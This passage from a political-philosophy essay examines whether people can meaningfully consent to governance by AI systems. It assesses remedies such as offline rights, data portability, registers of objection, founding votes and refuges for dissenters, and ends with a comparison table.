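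Two Swiss cantons have created a broader right. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Geneva supported adding a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution, including protection against abusive processing of personal data and a right to an offline life. Neuchâtel's voters approved a similar right by a similarly large majority in November 2024. A right to an offline life could require a staffed counter at every public office, or only that nobody has to own a smartphone. It also need not guarantee that a person makes the decision, because a clerk can type a paper form into the scoring system.

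Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people are more likely to accept AI decisions if they can get "a credible second look", including an impartial review with published timelines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result. He is writing about whether the public sees AI decisions as legitimate, not whether people have consented to them. A good appeal might lead Marta to accept a refusal she first thought arbitrary, but it would not show that she had agreed to let software judge her case, since she could appeal only after it had done so.

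Even in setting C, people could still have the option of choosing a human, because a global regime could employ human officials. But their choice would show consent only to a method of deciding cases. Marta would still have had no choice about the regime, which would write the official's instructions.

### Taking data and friends elsewhere

In setting B, people may stay with a provider because leaving would mean losing their records or their friends. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, personal data they have provided to a company, if the company processes it by automated means under a contract or with their consent. It does not cover what the company has inferred about them, or data that public bodies process for tasks in the public interest. A man can therefore take his uploaded photographs to a rival provider, but Marta can't take her housing file to a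 different ministry.

Interoperability goes further by letting people on different services deal with one another. For Nadia, the student who used an app only because her friends did, using it was worth −10 and being left out was worth −50. If she could message her friends from another service, being off the app might be worth only −5, so she would leave. If she stayed anyway, her use would be much better evidence that she liked the app.

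The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. WhatsApp began to offer this to European users in November 2025, with two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which are better known and promote their privacy, had already said they did not want to connect. Their reluctance is understandable, because someone who leaves WhatsApp but keeps writing to friends there still has to send messages through it.

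These rights make leaving easier, so they mainly help to make refusal bearable. They do not make providers differ from one another, and in setting C a person could download all her data and have nowhere to take it.

### Declining to resist

Lazar proposes that people show some endorsement of a ruler when they could resist without much hardship and don't. Nobody would have to leave, which makes the proposal attractive for setting C, where every other repair requires somewhere to go or someone else to deal with.

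People's silence is stronger evidence that they endorse a regime when more of its opponents would protest. Suppose that 400 of a town's 1,000 people endorse the regime and none of them protests. If half of the other 600 protest, 700 people are silent, and 57 per cent of them endorse the regime. If only a tenth protest, 940 are silent, and 43 per cent of them endorse it, barely more than the 40 per cent in the whole town. Opponents may stay at home even when protest is safe, because they are busy or think that one more person won't make a difference.

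A regime could give people who object a reason to say so. It might keep a public register of objections to each major AI system and be required to hold a binding vote on replacing any system that a fifth of adults objected to. If everyone knew this and could register an objection in a minute without penalty, silence would begin to resemble silence at a board meeting when the chairman has asked for objections. It would still be agreement only to a particular system, and only for as long as the regime honoured the votes.

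The regime would also have to be unable to quietly remove the register by design, as the designers of Lazar's Pre-Emptopolis removed disobedience. Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues" that such a place would lack. Rulers have to publish laws if they want people to follow them voluntarily, and people can break laws in public and invite others to join them. Software can enforce a rule that nobody has announced. It also makes protest less convincing, because clicking a button doesn't show the commitment of turning up in a square at some personal risk.

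Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that law also removes options by design. Some actions, such as marrying or standing for office, exist only because rules create them, and a government can make them impossible by not providing the rules. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and a woman could not defy this by issuing herself a credit card. Other actions, such as speaking, serve so many purposes that it is hard to block only the unwelcome uses. In 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and people online got past the filters by posting long strings of "good", "yes" and "correct".

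If Jørgensen is right, even a very controlling system would probably leave people some way to express dissent. But it could remove the formal kinds of resistance, including votes and appeals, and only those give a refusal any effect. A regime that measured its support by counting approving words would have counted the protesters who wrote "good" and "yes" as supporters.

### Voting before the exits close

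People might instead consent while they can still live under other governments. Suppose every country asks its adults whether to hand power permanently to a single regime run through AI, and after ten years of public debate, 90 per cent vote yes. These voters answered a clear question and could have said no, so their votes are much better evidence of consent than staying would be once the regime existed.

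The world has about 5.8 billion adults, so the 10 per cent who voted no would number about 580 million, more than the population of the European Union. A majority can bind those who lose a vote if they had already agreed to settle the question by voting, as members of a club may do when they set its subscription. Humanity has no such agreement about who should rule it. Rousseau would have called those who voted no foreigners among citizens, but unlike most foreigners, they would have no other country to go to.

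Within about thirty years, most people alive would have been too young to vote or not yet born, and Locke's point about fathers and sons would apply to them. A defender might reply that every constitution binds people who never voted for it, but this is easier to justify when it keeps a choice open for later generations than when it binds them to someone else's choice. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy, and few Germans born since then feel wronged. That clause protects their power to choose their rulers, which a permanent regime would take away.

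The yes votes might also not bind the people who cast them. Van der Vossen's *Consent to Unjust Institutions* quotes Rawls's view that nobody can have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government", which Simmons disputes. In practice, the voters also could not know what they were accepting. Someone who approved the AI systems of the founding year has not approved whatever replaced them forty years later, unless she agreed to accept any successor the regime chose. If the founders had created a danger to frighten people into voting yes, the votes would also fail Klosko's test of independence.

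The founders could require a new vote every twenty years. This would give later generations a say and let voters judge the systems that governed them, but the regime would no longer be irreversible. The regime would also have to preserve a workable alternative. Britain could leave the European Union in 2020 because it still had its own parliament, army and currency. If a global regime had let every such institution disappear, voters would be choosing between the regime and chaos, and a large majority for the regime would be weak evidence of consent.

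### Refuges that the ruler can revoke

Most of these repairs depend on someone who could withdraw them. A legislature can repeal the right to a human decision, and a state that sets aside territory for dissenters can take it back.

A refuge that the ruler can close is still a real alternative while it is open, just as a tenant who rents by the month has a home this month. If Marta turns down a good refuge today, she has had a choice today. But if the ruler closes it in March, her staying next year will not be evidence of consent. She may also turn it down because she expects it to close, in which case she is staying out of caution. The people who do move there will have to avoid annoying the ruler, so they will not be wholly outside his power.

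In a treaty of 1868, the United States promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. The reservation was not a refuge for dissenters, since the Sioux already lived in the region, but the episode shows that a more powerful party may break a promise of land when it wants the land back.

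The Amish are a more encouraging example. About 400,000 live in North America, mostly in the United States, under church rules that restrict technology. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from social security taxes in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. So courts and legislatures can protect a way of life that most people don't share. But the Amish gained these protections in a country with independent judges and contested elections, and they still have to obey most of its laws.

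In setting A, other states could help guarantee a refuge, and in setting B, a regulator could hold companies to their duties. In setting C, the only guarantee would come from the regime's own courts and constitution. If AI systems did the work of judges and police, that guarantee would be only as reliable as those systems' obedience to the law. A refuge that could defend itself would be safer, but then the regime would not govern the whole world.

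### Effects that reach people who opt out

A refuge can also fail without anyone closing it. Suppose a village refuses to use AI. It grows its own food but must buy £10,000 of medicine a year, which it pays for by selling 50 chairs at £200 each. If automated factories cut the price of a chair to £40, the village must sell 250 chairs to buy the same medicine. It would be no worse off if AI cut the price of medicine by the same proportion, and better off if AI cut it further, but nobody in the village can control which prices fall.

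An economy can affect people without ruling them. A baker loses customers when a rival opens across the road, but the rival doesn't govern her. So a shift in prices does not by itself make the villagers' refusal fail, but it can leave them worse off for refusing. If the village can no longer afford medicine, it is no longer a reasonable alternative, and people who stay outside it are no longer turning down a decent life without AI.

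Some effects are closer to rule. If a data centre upstream takes the village's water, or a drone patrol follows its children to the river, the villagers live under the kind of decisions they moved there to escape. The Amish show that a community can refuse much technology and still trade with its neighbours, but they sell handmade furniture to customers who want it and can afford it, and there would not be enough of those customers to support four hundred million people.

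A regime could pay the village enough to make up for what it had lost because of AI. This would keep refusal bearable, but the village would depend on a payment that the regime could stop.

The table assumes that rulers and companies carry out each repair in good faith.

| Repair | Counts as a sign of agreement | People know this | They can refuse | Refusing is bearable | Covers the power in use |
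|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters' territory | Yes, if the state announces it | Yes, if the state tells everyone | Yes, while there is room | Only if life there is decent | Only powers from which the territory is free |
| Secession | Weakly, for those who could have seceded | Usually, after a public campaign | Only for concentrated groups | Often, since people keep their homes | Not a foreign supplier's power |
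| Free choice of communities | Yes, for a community's own rules | Partly, because AI rules are hard to compare | Yes, but not the framework itself | Depends on the cost of moving | Not later changes, unless residents have a say |
| Lesser citizenship or fewer benefits | Yes, because the state asks | Yes | Yes, but the main duties may remain | Not if people lose police or doctors | Only what the state describes |
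| Human decision or offline route | Yes, for the method chosen | Yes, if the office explains it | Yes, where no exception applies | Only if the human route is nearly as good | The method, not the ruler |
| Portable data and connected services | A little better than use alone | No change | Yes, if another provider exists | Yes, this is the main gain | Only terms on which providers differ |
| Cheap and effective resistance | Yes, if someone asks for objections | Yes, if people know what silence means | Yes, if objections have an effect | Yes, if there is no retaliation | Only systems open to objection |
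| Worldwide founding vote | Yes, for those who vote yes | Partly, since the future is unclear | Only at the time, and the losers are still ruled | Yes, at the time | Not later systems or later generations |
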